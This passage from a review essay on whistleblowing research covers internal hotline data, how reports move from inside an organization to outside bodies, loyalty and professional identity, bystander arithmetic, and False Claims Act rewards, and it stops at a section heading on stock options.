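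Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analyzed nearly two million internal reports to more than 1,000 publicly traded American firms. The reports concerned matters such as accounting, harassment, workplace safety and theft. The data came from a company that runs internal whistleblowing systems and did not include names or the text of the reports, so the researchers could not judge individual cases. They described their results in a 2018 post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, when the study was still a working paper and covered about 900 firms, so the published estimates may differ from those in the post.

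They had three measures of how actively each firm used its system, one of which was the number of reports. More active firms tended to be older and more profitable. Firms tended to be less active if their governance rules shielded managers from shareholders, or if they had more discretionary accruals, which are accounting adjustments that managers can choose and sometimes use to make earnings look better.

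Firms that used their hotlines more also had fewer lawsuits. A firm one standard deviation above another in use, roughly the gap between an average firm and one more active than five in six others, had 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits in the following year and paid 8.9% less in settlements. Over the following three years, the differences were 6.9% and 20.4%. If hotline reports mainly reflected misconduct, firms with heavier use should have had more lawsuits.

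The results are therefore evidence against treating a high number of reports as a sign of a bad company. They fit the researchers' explanation that reports let managers correct problems before anyone sues. They also fit a simpler explanation, that careful managers both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits. If that is right, adding a hotline to a badly run firm might change little. In an interview with the law firm Constantine Cannon, Welch said that firms with more internal reports "are soliciting more", which is consistent with either explanation.

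The number of reports also doesn't measure trust directly, because nobody knows how many employees saw wrongdoing and kept quiet. And comparisons between firms are little help in interpreting a sudden change within one firm. If harassment reports at one warehouse jump from two to twenty in a month, the company should not assume that staff there have come to trust the channel more.

Accounts of the study disagree about external reports. NAVEX Global's *Independent Ground-Breaking Research Shows Strong Return on Investment for Whistleblower Hotline Use* (2018), a press release from the company that supplied the data, says that heavier hotline use is associated with fewer reports to regulators and other authorities. The researchers' summary says they found no association. NAVEX sells hotlines and had a reason to prefer the stronger claim, although it did not pay the researchers. IZA World of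 Labor, a review for policymakers, also says that encouraging internal reports reduces external ones, which may be true but is not something the working paper found.

### From inside to outside

Surveys usually record a report as a single event, but many people have to raise a concern several times. Vandekerckhove and Phillips reconstructed the order of events from notes the charity's advisers made during calls. They started with 1,000 cases from August 2009 to December 2010 and dropped 132 in which the caller intended to raise a concern but had not yet done so. Of the remaining 868 callers, 56% had raised their concern at least twice.

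| Attempt | Number of people | Internal | External | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 868 | 90% | 9% | 2% |
| Second | 484 | 72% | 24% | 4% |
| Third | 142 | 60% | 36% | 4% |
| Fourth | 22 | 46% | 50% | 5% |

In a typical case, a nurse might report missing medicines to her line manager and then to the hospital's director, and contact a regulator only after hearing nothing from either. The share who told a line manager fell from 52% at the first attempt to 14% at the second, while the share who told higher management rose from 22% to 33%. The researchers conclude that people look for a more independent recipient each time rather than simply switching from inside to outside. Most never reported outside the organization, and the last recorded recipient was a regulator or another outside body in 158 cases (18%).

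About 25% of callers reported a good result after their second attempt, compared with 16% after the first, and the researchers say that persistent whistleblowers tend to see themselves as more effective. But nearly all of the increase came from people turning to regulators and other outside bodies. Without those reports, the share with a good result rose only from 14% to 16%. Going back to management a second time helped very little, at least among people who were still calling an advice line.

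The sample limits these findings in other ways. The notes cover only what callers mentioned, so some may have gone outside after their last call. Most callers had already made one or two attempts when they called, and the charity advised them on how to stay within the protection of British law, so some of their later steps may reflect its advice. The minority who made a third attempt were persistent and may have been more willing to go outside from the start.

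Studies that don't use data from an advice line support the same basic sequence. Vandekerckhove and Phillips cite a 2008 study of the Australian public sector by Donkin and colleagues, in which 97% of whistleblowing began internally and 90% never left the organization. In a 2010 study of Norwegian public employees by Skivenes and Trygstad, 36% of whistleblowers had reported again because their first report brought no improvement or explanation.

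Raising a concern repeatedly can be dangerous for the employee. In 331 of the British cases, advisers had recorded how management responded to the first attempt. Management had dismissed the caller in 29% of these (about 96 people, or 11% of all 868 callers) and offered support in only 7%. Formal penalties and dismissals made up a larger share of its responses to later attempts. This may partly explain why external reporters suffer more retaliation in some studies. Smith argued in 2014 that people who go outside late have often already been through a failed internal process, so some of the retaliation may continue a conflict that began before the external report.

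### Thirty well-known cases

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, give a much more dramatic picture. They wanted to help governments design an office to receive reports of AI rule violations. They drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers on Wikipedia and the website of the Government Accountability Project, an American organization that supports whistleblowers. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries, most often intelligence and energy. Beri typically spent 90 minutes to three hours on each case, using interviews, news reports and academic sources to fill in 58 items of information.

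The typical whistleblower was in his mid-forties, well educated, and worked for an organization with more than 10,000 employees. At least 67% of whistleblowers made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. Half of first reports went to someone outside the organization, and at least 83% of last reports did.

Many of the results are ranges because the sources lacked information on some cases. Employers had retaliated against at least 17 of the 30 whistleblowers, and the evidence was unclear for another three, so the rate is between 57% and 67%. Harassment was the most common form of retaliation (27% to 37%), followed by unjust dismissal (20% to 30%). At least four people received death threats. Whistleblowing harmed the careers of 43% to 57% and helped the careers of 17% to 30%, including Erin Brockovich, who received $2.5 million after her case against a Californian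 energy company was settled.

In Beri's study, at least 87% of those who reported wrongdoing appeared to have a moral motive, but few acted on moral grounds alone, as far as the sources show. At least a third also had a grudge, and 27% had a financial motive. Beri compared several people's versions of events to avoid relying on flattering accounts, and left a motive blank when the evidence was thin. This makes the moral motives more credible, but it does not show that they caused the reports, because colleagues who stayed silent may have had the same misgivings. Beri collected some information about these colleagues, but it was too sparse to publish.

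The largest problem is that the sample contains only famous cases in which the report succeeded. Suppose that 1,000 people report wrongdoing, 900 of them inside first and 100 outside first. If one in 90 of the first group and one in 10 of the second become famous, each group will produce ten famous people. A study of those 20 would find that half reported outside first, when the true figure is 10%.

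The high share of external last reports has a similar explanation, since a case hardly ever becomes well known unless someone outside the organization hears of it. Retaliation is also more newsworthy than gratitude, so the retaliation rate in these cases is probably higher than the rate among whistleblowers in general. With only 30 cases, chance adds further uncertainty. Even if the sample were perfectly representative, finding that 15 of 30 people started outside would be compatible with a true share from about 31% to 69%.

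Beri and Baker acknowledge these limits and point out that some of their patterns match other research. The British data show the same movement from inside to outside, but the level of outside reporting differs, since only 9% of the advice-line callers had started outside. Their study is most useful as a description of what can happen when a report turns into a public conflict. Whistleblowers had to overcome doubts that anyone would act on the report in at least 40% of the cases, and fear of retaliation in at least 43%.

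Beri and Baker's figure for anonymity shows the same bias. Only four of the 30 sought it, and two of them later had their identities exposed. Beri and Baker attribute the low number mainly to the sample, since unnamed sources rarely become famous, and to the distress people were under when they made their decisions. They still recommend that an AI whistleblower office accept anonymous reports. This is reasonable, but it rests on the general argument for protecting people from retaliation, since the 30 cases contain almost no evidence on whether anonymity encourages reports.

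### Weak commitment or failed channels?

Employers and researchers have two competing explanations for why employees report outside the organization. One is that these employees never felt much commitment to the organization or have a grievance against it. The other is that they wanted the organization to fix the problem and went outside after it failed to. An employer who believes the first explanation will worry about whom it hires, but if it believes the second, it will look at how its managers handled the earlier reports.

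There is some evidence that employees who go outside are weakly committed to their employer. Some people report outside first, including 75 of the 868 British callers and about a quarter of the external reporters in the 2010 federal survey. At least a third of the famous whistleblowers had a grudge. But a grudge may begin when a manager ignores or punishes a report, and Beri and Baker do not say how many of these grudges came before the report. Reporting outside first is also a poor measure of commitment, because a loyal engineer may see no one inside who could overrule a chief executive who is falsifying test results.

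The evidence for failed channels is broader. In both the British and the federal cases, most people who went outside had tried inside first. The fullest account of how people come to go outside is from Rothschild and Miethe, who interviewed more than 200 American whistleblowers for a study published in 1999. As Vandekerckhove and Phillips summarize it, many had become whistleblowers almost by accident. They told a line manager and then senior management, expecting each to put things right, and considered outside authorities only after both had failed. Management's attempts to discredit or punish them convinced them that they were right and made them more determined. The interviews relied on memories of a bitter conflict, and people who lost their jobs may remember being more loyal than they were.

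The federal data do not depend on such memories in the same way. Dungan and colleagues found that only organizational factors, and therefore not loyalty, predicted whether employees reported inside or outside. Vandekerckhove and Phillips also cite a 1998 study by Sims and Keenan in which supervisor support, informal policies, and people's ideals about whistleblowing predicted external reporting.

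The working paper by Stubben and Welch fits this explanation less well. If people go outside because internal channels fail, firms with active channels should have fewer external reports, but Stubben and Welch found no such association. One possible reason is that an active channel isn't necessarily effective. A company that resolves 90 of 100 reports and one that resolves ten of 20 both leave ten dissatisfied people who may go to a regulator. A formal procedure may also encourage people to persist. In a study of the British health service by Lewis and Vandekerckhove, staff who had followed their employer's whistleblowing procedure were more likely than others to go outside when internal recipients did nothing or retaliated.

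Failed internal channels are the better explanation for most external reports, because they explain why external reports usually follow internal ones and why organizational factors matter. This explanation is much less secure for the minority of employees who go straight to a regulator or a journalist. None of these studies measured employees' commitment before they discovered the wrongdoing, so the studies cannot show whether that minority cared less about the organization or had already seen how it treated someone else's report.

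## How do loyalty to colleagues and professional identity affect reporting?

Whether loyalty keeps employees silent about wrongdoing depends on whom they feel loyal to. They may feel loyal to their employer, to the colleague responsible, to the team that would suffer if the wrongdoing came out, or to a profession whose rules the colleague broke. In the 2010 federal survey, employees who worried more about harming colleagues or the agency were slightly less likely to report wrongdoing, while those with more concern for others, which included a sense of public service, were more likely to report it.

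### Fairness and loyalty

Fairness means applying the same rules to everyone, while loyalty means giving special treatment to one's own friends, family or group. An accountant who reports a friend for padding his expenses is being fair but disloyal. Waytz, Dungan and Young (2013), in *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff*, proposed that whether people report wrongdoing depends partly on which of the two values they put first, and tested this in five online studies.

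In the first study, 83 people rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to report seven offenses, from taking $1 out of a restaurant's tip jar to a fatal stabbing. Their answers averaged 5.32 when the offender was a stranger and 4.27 when he was a close family member. People who put fairness further above loyalty were more willing to report (a correlation of 0.28), but separate ratings of fairness and loyalty did not predict willingness. This fits a tradeoff between the two values, since someone who cares a lot about both may be as torn as someone who cares little about either. However, the score used for that correlation also included two questions that made people choose between a fair person and a loyal one, and the correlation may come mostly from those answers.

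To test whether the values cause the difference, Waytz and colleagues had people write short essays before answering the same questions. Half argued that fairness matters more than loyalty, and half the reverse. The fairness group was more willing to report, by 0.47 standard deviations in an experiment with 142 people and by 0.36 in a second with 151. Most of the effect came from reports about friends and relatives. When the offender was a stranger, the two groups hardly differed (5.48 and 5.37 in the first experiment).

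Another experiment came closer to measuring behavior. In it, 157 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, wrote about why either fairness or loyalty matters among fellow workers. They then saw sloppy work, supposedly by the previous participant, and said whether the researchers should block that person from future studies and whether he had broken any rules. On a 7-point scale combining the two answers, the fairness group averaged 4.36 and the loyalty group 3.72, a difference of 0.37 standard deviations. Loyalty made a difference even though the worker was a stranger, perhaps because the essay had presented him as a member of the participants' own group.

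This experiment was very different from reporting a colleague. The researchers asked participants to decide whether to report someone, so nobody had to raise the matter themselves, and participants would never meet the person they reported. No group wrote a neutral essay, so it is unclear whether thinking about fairness encouraged reports or thinking about loyalty discouraged them. In a newspaper article about the research, Waytz and colleagues cautioned that a five-minute writing task would not cause government contractors to leak secrets.

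In the remaining study, 135 people recalled a real case in which they could have reported someone they knew. Those asked to recall a case they had reported said fairness influenced their decision more than loyalty did (7.98 versus 4.72 on a 10-point scale). Those who described a case they had not reported rated loyalty higher than fairness (7.55 versus 4.51). But loyalty is a more flattering explanation for silence than fear or indifference, so some participants may have credited it only in hindsight.

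*Conflicting Loyalties* (van Houwelingen, Bobocel and Okimoto, 2025) later used the same kind of essay in two experiments, with 393 and 192 online workers, and reported weaker results. The overall difference between the fairness and loyalty groups was not significant in either experiment. The differences were in the expected direction, at roughly 0.16 and 0.19 standard deviations, about half the size that Waytz and colleagues found for reports of a fellow worker. Together, the experiments suggest that prompting people to think about fairness has a small effect on reports that have no consequences for them, but they provide little evidence about reports that could end a friendship or a job.

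### Which group deserves the loyalty?

Shortly after Facebook fired her in 2020, Sophie Zhang leaked a memo alleging that the company had knowingly let prominent politicians misuse its platform. She said she had felt torn between loyalty to the company and loyalty to the world. Van Houwelingen and colleagues use her case to argue that many whistleblowers face a conflict between loyalty to a small group that a report would harm and loyalty to a larger group that it would help.

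The researchers expected people to favor the larger group when they think about a situation abstractly. Because people tend to think about distant events more abstractly, the researchers told some participants in their second experiment that a fellow worker had broken the rules 24 hours earlier and told others that it had happened 12 months earlier. Among participants who had written about loyalty, the average report score was 4.44 for the recent case and 5.09 for the old one. Among those who had written about fairness, it fell from 5.41 for the recent case to 4.76 for the old one, which the researchers had not predicted. The loyalty result would narrowly miss the usual significance threshold in a standard two-sided test, so the explanation remains tentative.

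Their third study gives a simpler reason to doubt that loyal people oppose whistleblowing. The researchers asked 355 people how much they valued being loyal, and how acceptable it would be to blow the whistle on a politician or members of one's own research lab. The correlation was 0.09, too small to distinguish from zero. If valuing loyalty generally made people disapprove of whistleblowing, the correlation should have been clearly negative.

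Research on loyalty to employers is inconsistent for a similar reason. In *Making Sense of Whistle-Blowing's Antecedents*, Vadera, Aguilera and Caza point out that an employee who reports internally can seem loyal, because the organization learns of the problem before the public does. If she goes to a regulator, people may call her disloyal to the organization but loyal to the public. They also cite Somers and Casal's 1994 study of 613 management accountants, in which those with moderate commitment to their employer were the most willing to report. Less committed accountants may not have cared enough to act, and more committed ones may have wanted to protect the organization's name. Researchers who test only for a straight-line relation could miss this pattern and conclude that commitment makes no difference.

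An employer could try to use these findings by describing a report as an act of loyalty to customers, patients or the organization's own purpose. Waytz and colleagues recommend appealing to this "larger loyalty", though none of their five studies tested whether it works. Colleagues may also be slow to see a report this way, even though the possibility of reporting may benefit the whole team. According to Dungan, Waytz and Young (2015), people in experiments cooperate more and act less selfishly when members of their group can report one another. But people who have taken part in something questionable often denigrate the person who speaks out against it.

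### When supervisors and co-workers agree

Co-workers can make a report feel like a betrayal or like the normal thing to do. In *Encouraging employees to report unethical conduct internally*, Mayer, Nurmohamed and colleagues (2013) examined how co-workers' influence combines with a supervisor's. They used survey data from 33,756 employees of 16 manufacturing and technology firms. Of these employees, 6,554 had seen someone violate their company's ethical standards in the year before the survey, and about half of those had reported it to management or another appropriate person.

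Observers were more likely to have reported if they rated their supervisor as ethical, for instance because the supervisor set a good example and kept promises. This difference was much larger among observers who thought their co-workers behaved ethically, and it nearly disappeared among those who did not. According to *Blowing the whistle on bad behavior takes more than guts*, a University of Michigan summary of the research, 65% of observers who rated both their supervisor and their co-workers highly reported what they saw, compared with 40% of those who gave either a low rating.

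These ratings have the same timing problem as other surveys of observers. An employee whose supervisor ignored her report would probably rate him less ethical afterwards. Some low-rated supervisors may also have been the wrongdoers, and employees could have had other reasons not to report them, such as the supervisors' power over promotions.

Mayer and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with 116 people, whose average age was 20.5. Each participant joined a chat with what appeared to be a six-person team competing for a $300 prize. The team's leader, whose messages the researchers wrote, stressed either following the rules or winning. Halfway through, a teammate said he had looked up useful information on his phone, which the rules prohibited. The three other teammates either objected or congratulated him. At the end, the researchers asked participants whether any issues had come up in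 working with others, and counted any mention of the teammate's internet use as a report.

Across all versions of the experiment, 47% of participants reported him. Neither the leader's message nor the teammates' reaction made a significant difference by itself. A leader who stressed the rules increased reporting only when the teammates objected to the cheating. Each version had only about 29 people, so the size of this combined effect is very uncertain, but it matches the pattern in the survey and in an earlier study that asked 197 new sales employees whether they would report a violation.

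One explanation is that a supervisor can promise not to punish a report but can't stop co-workers from calling the reporter a snitch. Mayer and colleagues' survey measured fear by asking whether management would see the employee as a troublemaker and whether co-workers would see her as a snitch. Each one-point rise in fear on a five-point scale lowered the odds of reporting by about a quarter, equivalent to a drop in the chance of reporting from 51% to about 44%. Being seen as a snitch may deter people more than losing an award. That could be one reason the federal survey's measure of fear, which was mostly about official penalties, did not predict reporting.

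The experiment showed no similar role for the belief that reporting is futile. But in the university's summary, Mayer names futility as one of the two main reasons people stay silent. The experiment was a poor test of whether futility matters, because the researchers asked for the information themselves and could easily have disqualified the team.

A boss can be supportive without insisting on ethical conduct, and support alone may not lead employees to report wrongdoing. Mayer and colleagues note that, in the 2005 meta-analysis of whistleblowing studies, general support from a supervisor correlated with stronger intentions to report (0.28) but with slightly less actual reporting (−0.12). The meta-analysts suggested that employees may want to protect a supervisor who has treated them well. If so, a manager who is kind to her staff but never mentions rules may hear less about wrongdoing than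 she expects.

### Reporting a friend

The same meta-analysis treated friendship and closeness in rank as one factor, although the two had opposite effects in the experiments that Batolas and colleagues pooled. Combining them may explain why the meta-analysis found, surprisingly, that people were more willing to report wrongdoers they were close to. Friends at work often have the same rank, so a study that records only whether an employee is "close" to the wrongdoer could find a positive effect, a negative one or none.

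The effect of friendship also varied widely between experiments. The table gives, in standard deviations, some of the results that Batolas and colleagues pooled. A negative number means people were less willing to report someone they were close to or liked.

| Participants | Imagined wrongdoing | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Military cadets, Philippines | A cadet breaks the ethics code | −1.34 |
| Undergraduates, US | A relative or a fellow student steals from visually impaired older people | −1.17 |
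| MBA students, China | Silence about a failing software project | −0.67 |
| Air Force cadets, US | A cadet breaks the ethics code | −0.63 |
| Software engineers, China | A team leader wants to hide a failing project from senior managers | −0.61 |
| Graduate accounting students, Indonesia | An audit partner allows overstated profits | −0.48 |
| Professional auditors, US | An audit manager considers a job offer from a client | −0.29 |
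| Registered nurses, US (two studies) | A nurse gives the wrong medication or doesn't wash her hands | −0.22 and −0.19 |
| Auditors at large firms, Singapore | An audit partner allows overstated profits | −0.14 |
| Online workers, US | A colleague exaggerates how well a device detects cancer in children | −0.12 |

Some of the largest effects of closeness come from cadets and from people who imagined reporting a relative. The smallest come from working adults who imagined a colleague putting patients or investors at risk. Friendship may influence the decision less when the harm to outsiders is serious, or friendships at work may be weaker than those at a military academy. Differences between countries don't seem to explain the variation. Batolas and colleagues found no sign that the effect of closeness depended on how collectivist a country's culture is.

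Rank had a much more consistent effect. In all seven experiments that varied it, people were less willing to report someone above them. In one of these, graduate students read about a case of falsified research data and were 0.39 standard deviations more willing to report a peer than someone above them. None of the experiments examined managers who discover wrongdoing by a subordinate or by another manager of equal rank.

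In these imagined cases, everyone has the same information, but at work, people usually know more about what their close colleagues do. A friend on the same project may be the only person who can tell that a set of results is fake, but she may also have the strongest reason to keep quiet.

### Do more witnesses make a report more likely?

In the bystander effect, people are less likely to help in an emergency when others are present. One reason is that each person feels less responsible if somebody else could act. Another is that people look to others to judge whether something is wrong, so a calm crowd can reassure all its members. Both could happen at work. If 20 analysts know that a manager altered a test result, each may assume that someone more senior has already complained and take the silence of the other 19 as a sign that the change was legitimate.

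But in a workplace, unlike in a street emergency, other witnesses could be an advantage. The analysts have weeks to compare what they know, they can confirm one another's accounts, and an employer would find it harder to discredit or dismiss several of them than one. More witnesses could therefore make each person either less or more willing to report. In Mayer and colleagues' experiment, every participant believed that three teammates had read the same message about cheating, and nearly half still reported it. The number of witnesses never changed, so the experiment didn't test whether people in a larger team would have reported less. The results do suggest that other witnesses' reactions matter, at least when a leader has also stressed the rules.

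Extra witnesses can raise the chance that somebody reports, even if they make each person less likely to do so. In the 2010 federal survey, 9.8% of observers (359 of 3,677) used an external channel. If 20 people witness the same wrongdoing and each independently has a 9.8% chance of reporting it externally, the chance that none of them does is 0.902^20, or about 13%, so the chance of at least one external report is about 87%.

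Suppose that feeling less responsible cuts each person's chance to a quarter of that, or 2.4%. The chance of at least one report from 20 witnesses would fall to 39%, still four times the chance with one witness. Each person's chance would have to drop to about 0.5% before 20 witnesses were no more likely than one to produce a report.

The assumption that people decide independently makes a bigger difference. Witnesses in the same organization have the same managers and hear the same stories about what happened to the last person who complained. Suppose that half of all organizations silence everyone, while in the other half each witness has about a 19.5% chance of reporting, double the average. The average witness is still as likely to report, but the chance of at least one report falls to about 49%, because it is almost 99% in the open organizations and zero in the others.

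These figures are not estimates for any real workplace, because the 9.8% is an average over very different cases. But the calculation shows why silence from a large group can be misleading. Twenty witnesses to real wrongdoing would all keep quiet about one time in eight under the first assumption and about half the time under the last. Under that last assumption, an outsider could learn little from their silence.

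### Seeing a report as part of the job

The presence of other witnesses should have less effect on whether someone reports if she thinks reporting is her own responsibility. Miceli, Near and Schwenk (1991), in *Who Blows the Whistle and Why?*, surveyed 653 directors of internal auditing who had seen what they considered wrongdoing in their organizations. The directors were less likely to have reported it if they did not feel compelled to, morally or by their role. They were also less likely to have done so if they rated their own job performance as below average or worked in a highly bureaucratic organization.

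All of these people held the same kind of post, so the result can't simply reflect a difference between auditors and other employees. The result suggests that people with similar jobs differ in what they think the job requires, and that this affects what they do. However, a director who said nothing about a fraud might have decided only afterwards that reporting it had never been his job.

Vadera and colleagues list this sense of role responsibility among the few personal characteristics that predict whistleblowing fairly consistently. In Treviño and colleagues' studies of reports about peers, people who saw reporting as part of their role were more inclined to report and more likely to have done so. This strengthens the case for it as a predictor, since many others predict only intentions to report.

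Professional identity is the degree to which people see themselves as members of a profession with duties beyond those to their employer. Taylor and Curtis (2010), in *An examination of the layers of workplace influences in ethical judgments*, studied it among audit seniors, who are experienced accountants but not yet managers. Seniors with a strong professional identity were more likely to say that they would report a violation they had observed. Taylor and Curtis treated loyalty to the profession, the firm and colleagues as separate influences. They had also expected commitment to the firm to increase willingness to report and commitment to colleagues to reduce it.

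In Curtis and Taylor's *Whistleblowing in public accounting*, auditors were more willing to report breaches of audit standards, which govern how they check a company's accounts, than a breach of the profession's code of conduct. They were also more willing to report if they trusted their firm to investigate and act, and less willing if the firm would disclose their identity. A strong sense of professional duty therefore doesn't remove the worry that reporting will achieve nothing or lead to retaliation. The CPA Journal's *Whistleblowing Intentions for Internal Auditors* (2021) also argues that internal auditors must believe the company will listen to them and not punish them if they are to report wrongdoing.

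*An Integrated and Empirically Tested Social Psychological Model of Whistleblowing* (Anvari, 2018) proposes that when a small group violates the values of a larger group it belongs to, members who identify strongly with the larger group feel responsible for correcting the wrong, which motivates them to report it. For example, a hospital doctor who identifies mainly with the medical profession would feel more responsible for correcting a concealed surgical error than one who identifies mainly with the surgical team. Anvari's studies support this sequence for people's motivation to report.

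Anvari also describes a case in which professional identity seems to have outweighed the law. In 2015, Australia made it illegal for health professionals to report on conditions and abuses in its detention centers for asylum seekers. The day the law took effect, more than 40 health workers and humanitarian staff publicly disclosed abuses at one of the centers. The government had lifted the restrictions on health professionals by October 2016. The case shows that a group of professionals can defy a threat of punishment, but acting together gave them some protection, and nobody knows how many of their colleagues agreed with them and said nothing.

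### Duties, licenses and professional bodies

Professional identity usually comes with other things that could encourage reporting. Take a nurse who sees a colleague give a patient the wrong drug and hide the mistake. If she thinks of herself as the patient's advocate, her identity gives her a reason to report it. If her contract or the law also requires her to report it, she can tell colleagues who accuse her of disloyalty that she had no choice. Staying silent is also risky if a licensing board could end her career for covering up the error. And it is easier to report if a professional association will advise her or pay for a lawyer.

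Most studies of auditors and nurses can't separate the effect of professional identity from the effects of knowing the rules and worrying about losing a license. An auditor with a strong professional identity may also know the rules better and worry more about her license. The distinction matters in practice because an employer can add a duty to report to its contracts in a week, while a license requires a legal authority to issue and revoke it. A duty may also do little by itself, because employees who must report problems may avoid learning about them if managers punish people who report.

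Outside support may be particularly important for reports made outside the immediate group. Anvari found that people's sense of their influence inside the group predicted whether they would object directly to the wrongdoers, while their sense of influence through an outside body predicted whether they would report the wrongdoing to someone outside the group. He expects influence through an outside body to depend on things such as institutional support, knowledge of the procedure and the power of the agency that receives the report. On this account, a junior nurse who could never win an argument with the head surgeon might still report him if she knew that a medical board would take her complaint and could act on it.

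Scientists are a useful comparison because many have a strong professional identity but need no license to do research. Anvari cites work suggesting that whistleblowing may be the main way scientific fraud comes to light. But when a doctoral student finds invented data, the person she would have to accuse is often the one she depends on for funding, a degree and references. This fits the experiment mentioned above, in which graduate students were less willing to report data falsified by someone with power over them than by a peer. Even a student who feels loyal to science as a whole may have no body outside her university that she trusts to protect her.

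Software engineers generally need no license either. In the experiment with Chinese software engineers, a team leader asked members to stay silent about a failing project and hide its condition from senior managers. Engineers who felt close to the person they would have to report were 0.61 standard deviations less willing to report. The difference was similar, at 0.67, among Chinese MBA students who read about a failing software project. By contrast, closeness had much less influence on practicing auditors in Singapore (0.14) than on Indonesian accounting students who read about the same kind of misstatement (0.48).

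This could mean that audit training and duties weaken the effect of friendship on reporting, while work in software does not. But the comparison involves only four experiments, and the auditors and accounting students lived in different countries. A failing project is also less clearly a case of wrongdoing than false accounts are. An engineer might reasonably think the team could still rescue the project, whereas an auditor who sees overstated profits knows which standard the partner has broken and that her profession expects her to object.

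## Do money, secrecy agreements and the ability to leave change what people report?

An engineer who thinks her profession expects her to report wrongdoing may still keep quiet because a report would cost her a salary or valuable shares, or because she has signed a contract that forbids her to talk. Lawmakers and employers can change these financial and contractual pressures faster than they can change anyone's sense of duty. Researchers can sometimes use such changes as natural experiments.

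### Rewards for exposing fraud

In the United States, the False Claims Act lets a private person sue on the federal government's behalf over fraud against it. The Justice Department investigates the claim in secret and decides whether to join the case. If the lawsuit succeeds, the whistleblower receives between 15% and 30% of the money recovered. Congress passed the Act in 1863, when suppliers were cheating the Union Army, and strengthened it in 1986.

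Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, looked for the effect of these rewards in 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news articles per case to find out who first exposed it. Someone other than the company's management or board did so in 152 cases. Employees exposed 17% of these, more than any other group, while auditors exposed about 10% and the Securities and Exchange Commission 7%.

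Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, compared with 14% in all other industries. The government pays many healthcare bills, so whistleblowers there can often claim a reward. Dyck and colleagues found no sign that employees in regulated industries were generally more likely to expose fraud. Employees exposed more fraud in industries with fewer layers of management, but accounting for this did not shrink the difference for healthcare.

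The percentages imply only about 20 healthcare cases, of which employees exposed seven to nine. The percentages also describe who exposed the known frauds, not how many observers reported what they saw. For example, employees might expose two frauds in each of two industries, while journalists and investors expose two in the first and 12 in the second. Employees would then account for half the cases in the first industry and a seventh in the second, even if they were equally willing to report in both.

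*Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) had a better test, because appeals courts raised the rewards in some parts of the country and not in others. In 1994, one court limited the Justice Department's power to influence settlements in cases it had not joined. In 2002, another let whistleblowers claim more damages than they had in their original complaint, and in 2007 a third allowed penalties far larger than the damages. Each ruling applied only to the district courts under that appeals court, so the study compared those districts with the rest of the country, using 5,138 lawsuits filed between 1994 and 2012.

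The districts where rewards rose received 6.9% more lawsuits than they otherwise would have. Other districts did not lose lawsuits, so whistleblowers were probably not just moving their cases to districts where rewards had risen. This is fairly strong evidence that larger rewards lead more people to report fraud to the government. But the rulings raised rewards that already existed, so the result doesn't show what would happen if a government introduced rewards where there had been none.

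By contrast, in the older study, Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that employees exposed more fraud after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 gave them new legal protections. With about 27 employee cases in total, though, they could easily have missed an increase.

### False reports and mixed motives

Critics argue that rewards attract people with weak or invented claims. Fewer than 30% of the lawsuits ended in a settlement, and an earlier version of the study (2019) cited this as a reason for concern that rewards trigger many meritless allegations. However, a claim about a real fraud can fail for lack of evidence. If the critics are right, claims should also get worse when rewards rise, but they seem to have improved. After the rulings, the Justice Department spent 36.5% longer investigating the average case, and the share of cases it joined and the share that settled each rose by about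 3%.

Part of this improvement may have come from the rulings themselves. After the 1994 ruling, the department could influence a settlement only by joining the case, which gave it a new reason to join. Dey and colleagues found that the rulings had much smaller effects on the lawsuits the department filed by itself, so it had probably not just become more active in those districts. But it could still have changed how it treated whistleblowers' cases.

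About 54% of the employees who filed these lawsuits said they had reported internally first, and the rulings did not reduce that share. The estimate of the change is fairly precise, with a 95% interval from a fall of 1.5 percentage points to a rise of 3.3. This is evidence against another worry, that people will go straight to the government for the money without giving their employer a chance to fix the problem.

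Because the reward is a share of the recovery, an employee could also earn more by letting a fraud grow before she reports it. The Act partly counters this by barring any lawsuit that repeats an earlier one, so anyone who waits may lose the whole reward to a colleague.

It is harder to tell whether money crowds out moral motives. An accountant who would have reported a fraud out of duty might keep quiet if she thought colleagues would call her greedy. The rise in lawsuits means larger rewards attracted more people than they put off, but some people may still have stayed away because of the money. The comparison would also miss people who dislike being paid at all, because they would have stayed away both before and after the rulings.

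Few federal employees said in 2010 that a cash award would encourage them to report, but the lawsuits suggest that money matters to at least some people. Spagnolo and Nyreröd reviewed the research on American reward programs in *Financial Incentives for Whistleblowers* and called it "rather encouraging". Rewards may also prevent some wrongdoing. Chicago Booth Review's *Do Corporate Whistle-Blower Laws Actually Deter Fraud?* describes research by Heemin Lee finding that laws of this kind can help deter fraud. If so, a successful program might eventually receive fewer reports.

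### What a reward is worth

Dey and colleagues estimate that a whistleblower under the Act can expect about $140,000. They multiplied the chance of a settlement (18.5%) by the average settlement ($3.8 million) and the whistleblower's typical share (20%). They also estimate that whistleblowers lose up to $6,500 a year in income compared with similar colleagues, so the expected reward would cover the loss for about 21 years.

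The average reward makes reporting look more financially attractive than it is for most people. 81.5% receive nothing, and those who are paid wait four years on average. A few very large settlements raise the average. In the three cases that had settled in Dyck and colleagues' sample, the rewards were $35 million, $35 million and $70 million. An employee with a mortgage may reasonably care more about the high chance of receiving nothing than about the average.

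The estimate of lost income is also probably too low. The researchers had no data on people's pay, so they used the median income of each person's neighborhood. A whistleblower who lost half her salary but stayed in the same house would be recorded as having lost nothing.

Rewards of this kind also depend on recovering money, because the employee is paid a share of it. Someone who reports that a supplier overbilled the army may become rich, but there is nothing to share if the report is about a concealed danger that has not yet cost anyone money. The evidence from the False Claims Act therefore shows how people respond to large payments for exposing fraud, and a program for reporting hazards would need another way to set the reward.

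### Shares and stock options

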